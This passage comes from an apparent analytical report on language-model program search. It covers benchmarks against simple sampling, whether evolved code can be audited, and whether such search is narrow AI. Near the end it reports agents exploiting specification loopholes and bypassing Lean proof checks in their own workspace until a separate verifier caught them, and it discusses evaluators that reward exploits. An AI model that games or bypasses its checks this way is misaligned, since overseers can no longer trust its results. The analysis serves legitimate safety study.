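No company in these cases is known to have replaced a learned policy with an evolved program. The programs that reached production at Google replaced rules written by people. Only inlining and routing offer a fairly direct comparison between evolved code and a trained network. Half the rows contain evidence that program search saves engineering work, though much of that evidence comes from the systems' own developers.

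Program search may have succeeded where it did because the language model has prior knowledge, code is compact, the search uses few evaluations, and nobody has to design states, actions and networks.

### Knowledge in the model and in the prompt

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. With the same computing budget, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems when its prompts contained no background material, and worse on matrix multiplication when it used a single small model instead of its usual mix. Novikov and colleagues published only curves, averaged over three runs, and AlphaEvolve had succeeded on both problems. The tests therefore show that knowledge helped there, but not how much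 it helps elsewhere.

Some of this knowledge also comes from the user. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square. The prompt states the best known result, suggests placing larger circles near the center and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little more than the problem. Six runs are few, but they show how better hints can make a system's search method look better.

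### Short programs and well-chosen search spaces

Several of the winning programs are very short. The scheduler's function is a single formula, the load balancer assigns experts in zigzag order, and in register allocation a constant did almost as well as LLVM's elaborate rule. A few lines of code can express rules this simple exactly, while a neural network has to approximate them with thousands of weights.

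A smaller search space isn't always better. When Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only the part of the matrix multiplication program that measures error, it did worse than when it could edit the whole file. They also suspect that highly symmetric answers are easier to find with a program that constructs them directly, and other answers with a program that searches for them. A person chooses which kind of program to evolve before AlphaEvolve starts.

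Gideoni and colleagues measured how much the formulation of a problem can matter, using a problem from Fourier analysis where the goal is to lower a bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and their three simpler or cheaper methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, so the choice among them hardly mattered. The new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

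### The number of evaluations

PrefixRL needed about 500,000 steps to design 64-bit adders, whereas Magellan tested few enough candidates to time a real compiler for each one. Needing fewer tests is an advantage when each one is slow. But the counts aren't directly comparable, since a PrefixRL step changes one operation in a circuit, while a candidate in program search is a complete program that the evaluator may run on hundreds of inputs.

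Testing fewer candidates doesn't always save time. MLGO's policy gradient run took about 12 hours on 100 parallel processes, while Magellan's searches for smaller programs took about a day and a half. A search can also test many more candidates and get a worse result. Ishibashi and colleagues' coding agents matched AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score after spending about $38. OpenEvolve, using a different model, wrote more than 4,200 programs for about $390 and never came close to that score.

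### What engineers still have to design

Program search needs no network or action space, but building the evaluator can take a lot of work. Smith built The Little Scientist, a system that writes programs to find the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. At first, the search went 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement. Smith traced the problem partly to an artificial benchmark that didn't match the real task, and partly to software that deleted detailed test results before the agent could read them. After a four-week rebuild, the next search ran for ten days and produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool for this task.

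Noisy tests cause another problem, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favors those whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and random error typically shifts each measurement by 4 percentage points. The highest-scoring one will appear to be about 59% accurate.

Gideoni and colleagues saw this effect when they had search systems design *scaffolds* for answering mathematics competition questions. A scaffold is a sequence of language-model calls that together produce an answer. The accuracy of the winning scaffolds fell by more than 10% between the questions used for selection and a new set. A handwritten scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost only about 5% and scored higher than the winning scaffolds on the new set. Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing one produced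 a scaffold about as good as the handwritten one.

### Evolution against plain sampling

The evolutionary loop may matter less than these systems' names suggest. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One samples independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generates a batch of programs, then puts a random selection of the working ones into the prompts for the next batch. It doesn't favor higher-scoring programs, so it lacks the selection that an evolutionary algorithm depends on.

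The table shows results on six of the nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, except AlphaEvolve, whose budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
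| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of the nine problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate and test many programs at once. In a separate test on ten programming-contest problems, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

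Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, which weakens the comparison. ShinkaEvolve also divided its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models, while the simple methods used only the strongest, so some of the simple methods' success may come from the model. There is little reason to suspect a bias against ShinkaEvolve, because Risi, a coauthor, works at Sakana AI, the company that built it.

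In another of AlphaEvolve's tests, removing evolution lowered the scores on both problems. The version without evolution gave the model the same initial program every time, so it couldn't build on anything it had found, whereas sequential sampling can. The apparent conflict between the two studies is resolved if reusing earlier programs matters a good deal and the rules for choosing among them matter much less.

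Building on earlier programs probably helps most when a good solution takes many steps. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to reach one of its matrix multiplication programs, and none of the $20 methods came near its 593 spheres. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such contests, on two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernel tests fit this pattern, since building on earlier kernels made untrained search more than twice as effective.

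A very small loop can also produce record-breaking results, although the loop may not be the reason for them. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used one model, Claude Fable 5.1, and kept only the best program so far. The search ran overnight on a home computer and cost $27.72. For ten numbers of circles between 101 and 114, it beat the records on Packomania, an online collection of the best known packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%.

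The simple program that Sander started from had beaten all ten records before the first call to the model. The final packings exceed the old records by 2.59 in total, and the loop can account for at most 0.59 of that. For 26 and 32 circles, which researchers have studied much more, the loop matched the records or came within a millionth of them but didn't beat them. The large gains are therefore better evidence that the old records were weak than that program search is effective.

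The loop improved its starting program, mostly at the beginning. The total for all twelve sizes rose by 0.57 over the first $4.96 of spending and by only 0.02 over the remaining $22.76. Sander also tried the system on mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers, and 75% of the attempts failed to produce usable code.

Smith expected a more careful procedure than evolution to help. The agent in The Little Scientist had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When progress stopped, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem. Smith then removed parts of this procedure to find out which mattered, running each version ten times. The table compares two versions with the best of 15 independent programs from the same model. On the held-out data, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance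 and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average search score after 15 programs | Best program on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Full hypothesis procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Independent programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop, with little more than the problem and the last attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The full procedure did worse than independent sampling during the search and used 111 million tokens per run instead of about 15 million. In the versions that required the agent to predict scores, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and this didn't improve with practice.

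The minimal loop clearly beat sampling during the search, but its advantage disappeared on held-out data. In a run of another version without the hypothesis procedure, the search score kept rising while the held-out score fell from 0.844 to 0.699. Evolutionary systems did about as well as the other methods on held-out data, and one CodeEvolve run had the highest held-out score, 0.882. Smith concludes that such searches mainly extract and recombine what the model already knows. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment covered only one problem and one model, GLM-4.7. A loop could have an advantage on a problem that needs a longer chain of improvements.

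### Larger and smaller models

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small one. The models' tasks probably explain the difference. FunSearch's short prompts gave a larger model little extra information to use, and a small, fast model could write more candidates. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain more information, and its edits are more complicated. Novikov and colleagues don't run both systems with the same models to test this explanation.

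Model size also matters less when a task is nearly solved. In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing tests, the small GPT-5.1-codex-mini came within 0.00001 of GPT-5.2-codex's best result, at $42 a run instead of $391. At smaller budgets, though, the larger model scored higher for the same money. Models also differ in ways other than size. In OpenEvolve, the small coding model scored 2.481 and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 only 2.419.

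### Plasma control

Neural policies are still strong at controlling fusion experiments. A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped chamber. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. If a displacement of one millimeter doubled every millisecond, it would exceed a meter after ten milliseconds. The controller therefore has to continually read magnetic sensors and adjust the coils that shape the field.

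In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a network trained by reinforcement learning could control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, by adjusting its magnetic coils. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the network at first used coils intended for another purpose, because nothing in its training had ruled them out. The team removed those coils from the permitted actions and retrained it.

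Research on such controllers has continued. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for the DIII-D, EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U and KSTAR tokamaks, some of it only in simulation. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) uses the method to control the plasma's height in the chamber. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) instead uses another kind of neural network. It reports precise control of the plasma's shape in experiments on TCV, but routine use is still a goal.

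Networks are probably used here because the controller must turn many noisy measurements into coordinated commands for many coils, and each command changes the measurements that follow. Training can gradually adjust thousands of weights to fit such a relationship, while an evolved program would need suitable logic and good values for many constants. Speed alone doesn't explain the choice, because program search calls its language model only during the design stage, and a short evolved function could run at least as fast as a network.

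Reinforcement learning's more detailed feedback also matters more here. A controller that issues a command every millisecond makes 1,000 decisions in a one-second experiment, and plain program search would produce only one score for all of them together.

Evolved code may still be able to control a plasma. Engineers ran tokamaks with handwritten control systems long before they tried neural networks, and researchers have used language models to revise code for slower control tasks, such as choosing video quality every few seconds. No published tokamak controller seems to have come from program search, though someone may have tried. A team that wanted to try could reuse the simulators built for reinforcement learning as a large part of its evaluator.

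## Whether evolved programs are easier to audit than learned policies

Novikov and colleagues say they preferred an evolved function to reinforcement learning in Borg partly because it is easier to interpret and debug. Dwivedula and colleagues likewise call generated policy code safer and more interpretable than neural networks. The argument is that engineers can read source code, test it, change one line, and go back to an earlier version when something breaks.

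A compiler team can also store, restore and test versions of a network. The inlining network that Magellan was compared with, for example, is version 1.2 of a published release, and a team can test it on as many programs as it likes. But nobody can find a readable rule in the weights, and it is hard to correct one bad decision without disturbing others. The usual remedy is more training, which may change thousands of decisions that were fine.

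How much this matters depends on what an auditor is trying to do:

- predict what the rule will do with a given input
- find the cause of a bad decision
- prove that something always or never happens
- notice behavior that nobody asked for

A learned policy can do well on all four if it is small enough. The policy in the three-job example gave each job a priority of 3 × length + 0 × place in the queue. Suppose training had left the second weight at 0.01 instead of zero. The longest job would still have the highest priority in any test with a short queue, but a one-hour job more than 300 places behind a two-hour job would outrank it. Anyone can work this out from the two weights. Real networks are harder to audit because they have thousands of weights, but evolved programs can also be too complicated to follow.

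### Reading Magellan's inlining rule

Chen and colleagues published Magellan's full rule for making programs smaller, so anyone can try to audit it. At 143 lines, it is short enough for an engineer to work out by hand whether it would inline any given call, and to find the line that caused a bad decision. The strategy is also visible in the code, which sets generous limits for functions with a single caller and for functions that don't write to memory, because inlining these often lets the compiler delete other code.

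Reading the evolved rule also exposes a doubtful assumption. Inlining a function with a single caller saves space only if the compiler can then delete the original, which it can't do when code in other files might call the same function. LLVM's handwritten rule checks for this case, but the evolved one doesn't. The linker can often remove the leftover copy later, which may be why the omission did little harm in the search.

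Some of the code does nothing, or almost nothing:

- A constant argument adds 10 to the budget, and an "undefined" argument, a placeholder for which any value will do, is supposed to add 5. LLVM counts undefined values as constants, and the rule tests for constants first, so the 5 never applies.
- More than a dozen lines deal with arguments of the wrong type. LLVM identifies the called function here only if the types match, so these lines never run.
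- Functions with a single caller get a bonus of 80, which the language model's comment describes as a significant increase. But the rule has already accepted all such functions of up to 150 instructions. For longer ones, the bonus usually raises the budget from 25 to 105, which is still too low.

None of this makes the compiled programs larger, so the search did not select against it. But it misleads readers about which parts of the rule matter.

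A more serious problem appears when somebody edits the rule. It stores the budget as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. For functions that the compiler should keep small, it subtracts a penalty of 20 from the starting budget of 25. The code is supposed to set the budget to zero if the penalty is larger, but it checks only after subtracting, when the negative result has already wrapped around to a huge positive number. An engineer who raised the penalty to 30, to make the rule stricter, would give calls without arguments a budget of 4,294,967,291, and the compiler would inline those functions at almost any size. The published numbers never trigger this, and a careful reviewer would catch it. But ease of editing is one of the main reasons to prefer code, and here an obvious edit has the opposite of its intended effect.

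The rule for making programs faster is harder to explain, because an autotuner set ten of its numbers. For example, the rule cuts the budget by 21% when the calling function has more than 9,207 instructions. A reader can see what that does but not why the limit is 9,207 rather than 5,000. The autotuner also changed the penalty for functions that call themselves from 50 to 22. This penalty has no effect, because the surrounding code rejects all such calls before the evolved function runs, but a reader couldn't tell that from the evolved function alone.

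Chen and colleagues warn against equating short code with maintainable code. LLVM's rule has to balance size and speed, and they consider it unclear whether an evolved rule with both goals would stay as short. AlphaEvolve can also edit files of several hundred lines, where dead branches and unexplained numbers would be harder to spot. Evolved programs tend to grow without scoring better, a problem long known in genetic programming as *bloat*, and researchers often penalize length to prevent it.

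### Short rules that take experiments to understand

Even an expert can fail to understand a program of a few lines. Herrmann and Pallez tried to explain the bin packing rules from FunSearch and EoH. FunSearch's rule for the OR library was the easy one to explain. It is a list of cases, and ten of its lines never affect a decision because they give bins a lower score than an empty bin, which is always available.

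The rule for Weibull data is shorter but much more obscure. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free out of 100, it calculates

(*b* − 100)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.

It makes this score negative unless the item fills the bin exactly. Then it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. The item goes to the bin with the highest result.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 50, 90 and 100 units free. The table shows the bins' scores in two different orders.

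| Order in the list | Bin with 50 free | Bin with 90 free | Empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 90, 100 | −64.1 | 56.4 | 1.3 | the bin with 90 free |
| 90, 50, 100 | −56.4 | −7.7 | 57.7 | the empty bin |

The decision depends on the order of the bins, which has nothing to do with how well the item fits. A reader can calculate every score and still not know what the rule generally does. Herrmann and Pallez worked out its general behavior by comparing its choices, item by item, with those of a rule that always uses the emptiest open bin. FunSearch's rule tended to open a new bin when adding the item to the emptiest open one would have left less than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. Their summary is only approximate, since following it would put the item in the bin with 90 units free in both rows of the table.

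They conclude that this work was no different from studying a black box. They use a definition from earlier research, which calls a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They judge that a reader could not have predicted that the Weibull rules from FunSearch and EoH would beat best fit. That is a demanding standard, since the code of best fit doesn't reveal how well it performs either. An auditor looking for dangerous decisions may need less, but it is hard to see even what FunSearch's Weibull rule will usually do.

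Explanations written by the language model don't solve this. In EoH's rule, one line is commented as penalizing large bins, but it gives a larger bonus to bins that would have a lot of space left.

Sim and colleagues mapped which kinds of packing problem each rule handles well or badly. This can find weaknesses that nobody would see in the code, but it uses only the rules' results, so it would work just as well on a neural network. No published experiment seems to have compared how many faults engineers find when they review an evolved program and a learned policy for the same task.

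### Learned policies that people can read or verify

Researchers can prove some things about small networks without understanding them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that checks whether a network can ever violate a stated property. They applied it to experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any given combination of positive and negative units, the network reduces to linear formulas. Reluplex can rule out most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations without trying each one. One property it checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed.

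A comparable property for inlining would be that making an argument constant never changes the decision from inlining a call to not inlining it. This is easy to confirm in Magellan's rule for reducing program size, because a constant argument only adds to the budget. Checking it for a network would require a tool like Reluplex, and the work grows quickly with the network's size.

Another option is to replace the network with a simpler model. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a policy learned by reinforcement learning. A tree trained only on the network's recorded decisions makes mistakes and ends up in situations that the network never encountered. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the same situations, adds these examples to the data and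 trains a new tree.

The method also concentrates on the decisions that matter most. It weights each situation by the estimated value of the best action minus that of the worst, and samples the tree's training data in proportion to these weights. If the two values are 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If they are 10 and 2, the weight is 8, so the situation is 80 times as likely as the first to appear in the training data. Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and one that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. These are small tasks, though, and a tree with thousands of tests would be no easier to read than a long program.

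*Programmatic reinforcement learning* produces policies as source code. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to drive a simulated racing car. They then searched a small, purpose-built language for a short program that behaved as much like the network as possible. The programs were readable and handled unfamiliar tracks better, but the network drove faster laps.

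So readable policies don't require a language model. But a language model can write them in an ordinary programming language, without needing a specially designed language or a trained network to imitate.

### Proof as a substitute for reading

An auditor who has a proof that a program is correct for every permitted input may not need to read the program at all. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) relied on such proofs in a search for large quantum programs. No existing quantum computer can run these programs and ordinary computers can't simulate them, so the search couldn't use the usual method of evaluating each candidate by running it. Instead, teams of agents based on Google's Gemini 4 had to write each program together with a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

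The researchers began each search by writing a specification of what the program must do and how to count its cost, with gaps for the program, its claimed cost and the proofs. The correctness proofs work backwards from the required result. Suppose an ordinary program adds 1 to *x* and then sets *y* to 2*x*, and *y* must not exceed 10. Before the second step, *x* can be at most 5, so before the first it can be at most 4. If the specification guarantees that *x* starts no higher than 4, the program is correct for every allowed value. In the quantum version, each condition is satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false.

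The measure of resource use was the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of *T gates*, which are especially resource-intensive operations. The agents reduced this product by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation of how fusion fuel slows down a fast particle.

On a smaller task, computing the arcsine function, the agents first used only a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reached a cost of 415,000. When the researchers lifted the restriction and relied on proofs, the cost fell by another 11% to 370,000. Most of the improvement therefore came from search with ordinary tests, but the last reduction used programs that would have been hard to check without Lean.

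Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that the figures are Google's own and that Google's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. But Google has published the specifications, programs and proofs, so outsiders can check the programs' correctness and resource use. They would still have to judge whether the older programs used for comparison were the right ones. They can't check the 0.7% saving in Borg in the same way.

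### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept the proof.

Shirobokov and colleagues encountered such loopholes. Some candidates with valid proofs exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a type of quantum operation, to score better without improving the circuit. The researchers and agents closed the loopholes by revising the specifications. The researchers had also anticipated that agents might weaken the statement to be proved or add convenient assumptions, so a separate verifier compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. This check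 prevents tampering but can't catch mistakes in the original specification.

A specification can also be too strict. In one chemistry simulation, the program had to be correct even for states that can't occur in nature, because the older method was. The agents therefore could not propose a more efficient program that worked only for real molecules.

In pure mathematics, too, a formal statement may not match what its author intended. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to produce a claimed proof of a conjecture about quantum computing. Lean accepted the final theorems. According to the company's documentation, however, a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture, and one theorem depends on an earlier result that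 nobody has formalized.

The most important property of many evolved heuristics is hard to specify. Magellan's rule can't make a compiled program incorrect, but engineers also want to know whether it will keep next year's programs small. That depends on code nobody has written yet, so they have to keep measuring program size, as they would with a neural network.

### The program and the model that wrote it

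Once Magellan's rule is part of a compiler, Gemini plays no role in its decisions. An engineer who has checked the rule doesn't need to know why Gemini wrote it that way. This is an advantage over a system that calls a language model while it runs.

But an audit of an evolved program covers only that program. Another search with the same model will produce different code, which needs its own review, and a clean result from the first search is little evidence that the model won't exploit the next evaluator. In the quantum searches, some agents submitted candidates that had bypassed the Lean checks in their own workspace, and the separate verifier or other agents caught the faulty ones. The published circuits don't show this, so an auditor who wants to learn how the model behaves has to examine the rejected candidates and the search records.

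## Whether search with a general model is still narrow AI

Magellan's inlining rule does one job inside a compiler. Gemini, the model that wrote it, can also translate letters and explain tax forms. Narrow AI usually means a system whose competence or use stays within one task or domain, so whether Magellan's search was narrow depends on which part of it the word describes. At least four things can be narrow:

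- the model's abilities, meaning everything it could do if somebody asked
- the task that the evaluator sets
- the channels through which the system can act, such as tools, a network connection or a lasting memory
- the product that people finally use

| | Model's abilities | Task | Channels | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Splitting tensors into patterns | Fewer multiplications | Moves in its own game | A multiplication algorithm |
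| FunSearch | Writing many kinds of code | For example, a larger cap set | The text of one function | A short function |
| AlphaEvolve, one model call per mutation | Most work with text and code | Whatever the user's evaluator scores | Text edits to marked blocks of code | A program |
| Search with coding agents, such as Vesper | Most work with text and code | Whatever the user's evaluator scores | Files, commands and a shared database | A program |
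| Magellan's rule, once in a compiler | No model left | Whether to inline a call | A yes or no to the compiler | The rule itself |

AlphaTensor is narrow in its abilities, its input and output channels, and its task. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use models with broader abilities, and coding agents also have more input and output channels. The task in any single run, however, is usually still as narrow as AlphaTensor's.

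The text that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce can do more than ordinary text, because the evaluator runs it as a program. If the evaluator's machine has an unblocked network connection, a candidate program can use it. Magellan's rule is also C++ code inside a compiler, and such code could in principle open any file the compiler can. Engineers can tell that this rule only returns yes or no by reading its code.

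The product isn't always narrow either. Novikov and colleagues list neural network building blocks and safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses. In these cases the evolved code may be short and specific, but the system people end up using can be a general model.

### The case for bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) probably gives the best argument for calling these searches narrow, although it predates all of them. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Each service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops.

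His main example is translation, where the system takes in text, returns text and is then finished. Knowing physics, history and psychology might help it translate better, but it would still only translate. One call to AlphaEvolve's proposer fits this description well, because the model gets a prompt, returns some edits and has no further part in what happens to them.

Drexler also separates development from use. An online translation system doesn't have to contain the machinery that built it, and a stable product with one purpose can go through long testing before release. Magellan shows this separation clearly, since its search needed a large model and days of computing, while the result added to the compiler was 143 lines of code. Drexler adds that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The search for a better inlining rule doesn't require open-ended activity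 in the world, and it ends when the budget runs out.

Another part of Drexler's argument has held up less well. He expected strong optimization to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, because they take up resources. For example, he thought an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. His expectation holds for the shipped program, because the evaluator's time limit disadvantages any candidate that spends time on something irrelevant to its score.

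Google trained Gemini once for many tasks, without optimizing it for inlining, which spreads the cost of training over all of them. A company with one design problem can rent such a model for a few dollars, whereas training a specialist from scratch takes much more money and work. The extra abilities cost that company little, so market pressure hasn't removed them.

This is consistent with Drexler's claim that a system with broad knowledge can do a bounded task, but the bounds have to come from how people use the model, because the model itself has few. Drexler argues that engineers can control an opaque model by controlling its inputs and outputs, since a component can't pass on information it never received. He also claims that optimization reduces risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects. Evaluators in program search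 commonly limit time and memory, but few penalize side effects.

### General-purpose models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act separates models from systems for the sake of legal certainty (Recital 97). Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI *model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model becomes a system only when developers add other components, such as a user interface.

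A system can contain a general-purpose model without being a general-purpose system. Under *Recital 100*, such a system counts as general-purpose if including the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. A company that connects Gemini to an evaluator for warehouse routes and sells only route planning would have a good argument that its system has one purpose.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify as narrow when it is offered as a cloud service, because each customer supplies a different evaluator. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it was becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system". That phrase closely matches the Act's wording, although they were describing the system's usefulness rather than its legal status.

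Whether the warehouse company's system is narrow depends largely on whether the evaluator counts as part of it. If so, the system is a route planner; otherwise, it is a general program writer that the company is using for routes. The Act's test covers what a system can do, not only what people use it for, and the company could use its loop on another problem by writing another evaluator.

It is also unclear whether the shipped program is an AI system at all. Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and a fixed list of conditions about instruction counts probably doesn't do that. However, the exclusion in Recital 12 is for software whose rules people alone have defined, and a language model and an autotuner wrote Magellan's rules. The answer matters little here, because the Act imposes no obligations on minimal-risk systems, and a rule for making programs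 smaller would almost certainly count as minimal risk.

### One model behind every evaluator

One argument against calling program search narrow is that it uses a general model. AlphaEvolve's proposer can switch from matrices to cache policies once someone supplies a new evaluator, whereas AlphaTensor could not have designed a cache policy.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported results from using AlphaEvolve on a wide variety of tasks. It improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In a power grid problem, it raised the share of cases where a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. These are Google's own figures, but the variety of the tasks is not in doubt. Any single search is narrow because of its evaluator,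 which the user wrote and can replace.

Program search also needs a trained general model. AlphaEvolve depends on large language models, whereas AlphaTensor could have produced its results without them. This dependence alone is weak evidence that program search is general, since a calculator app depends on a general-purpose computer and nobody calls the app general for that reason. Dependence on a general model is a strong objection only for people who think such models are dangerous in themselves, for example because someone could steal or misuse them. These people would prefer that general models not exist, and a useful narrow application gives companies another reason to build them.

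### Gains that return to the model

Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries make it easier to build the next Gemini. Gemini wrote a kernel heuristic that cut its own training time by 1% and helped produce later versions of the model. Novikov and colleagues report that Jeff Dean described the evolved circuit in Google's new chips as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

The known effect on training time is small. If ten generations of models each cut training time by another 1%, training would still take 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the original time. Google has not published a total for all such gains, so the real figure could be larger. One good idea about network design could also matter more than many faster kernels.

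However, this kind of feedback doesn't make a system general. AlphaChip has laid out parts of the TPUs on which Google trains its models, but it is as narrow as AlphaTensor. A faster TPU lets AlphaChip finish training sooner, but AlphaChip still only places components. AlphaEvolve differs because its improvements can go into Gemini, the model that proposes its candidates. A better Gemini proposes better candidates for nearly every evaluator, including those that score parts of Gemini's own training.

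Drexler foresaw something like this loop and didn't regard it as a problem for his view. He described AI tools automating more and more of AI research, with the technology improving itself through many separate services, none of which rewrites itself. He would presumably call AlphaEvolve's kernel search a bounded service even though it speeds up Gemini. If he is right, narrow services can together speed up the development of general AI, so keeping each service narrow wouldn't be enough to slow that development.

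### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) replaces the single scale from narrow to general with three dimensions: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that are high on all three, and he wants to prevent them.

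*Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of Aguirre's essay, is about the systems he would keep, which he calls Tool AI. The least worrying of these have only one of the three properties. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take a major effort.

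AlphaTensor belongs with AlphaGo, from which it descends. AlphaEvolve has two of the properties, because its proposer is general and capable, but it acts only when the surrounding code calls it. Coding agents add some autonomy. Vesper's agents work alone for up to an hour and decide which parts of the program to change. They are still far from choosing their own goals, but they are closer than AlphaEvolve to the combination Aguirre wants to rule out, even when both systems get the same score on the same 26-circle packing problem.

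Aguirre also approves of composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. The whole system may be general and highly capable, as long as none of its opaque components is close to AGI. AlphaEvolve looks like such a system, since everything except the language model that proposes programs is ordinary code. But program search gets most of its ability from that model, and developers want the strongest one they can get. If the model comes close to AGI, the system no longer meets Aguirre's condition, however narrow the evaluator is.

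He asks for guarantees for autonomous systems, meaning an estimate of the probability that something goes wrong and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He hopes that formal proofs could eventually supply some of these guarantees. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a program search with coding agents.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system without agency that would explain observations instead of acting on the world. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The designers would not train it to please people or achieve results. It would have broad knowledge, so it would not be narrow in the sense of having few abilities. Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to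 combining intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them.

A proposer that only returns text already partly fits this description, but the loop around it doesn't. An evolutionary search tries things, keeps what scores well and tries again, so the loop as a whole pursues a high score even if the model inside it has no goal. Replacing the proposer with Scientist AI would leave this loop unchanged, but Scientist AI might be more useful as a check. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could estimate how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm, and that other software could block the action if the risk is too high. In program search, it could similarly estimate the probability that a candidate exploits the evaluator. Vesper's second agent does a similar job, but it is itself an agent and could mistakenly let an exploit through. Scientist AI is still a research plan, and nobody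 has yet shown that it would do the job better.

### What a fixed evaluator confines

A fixed evaluator decides which candidates survive, but it doesn't decide what the proposer writes. It also rewards exploits.

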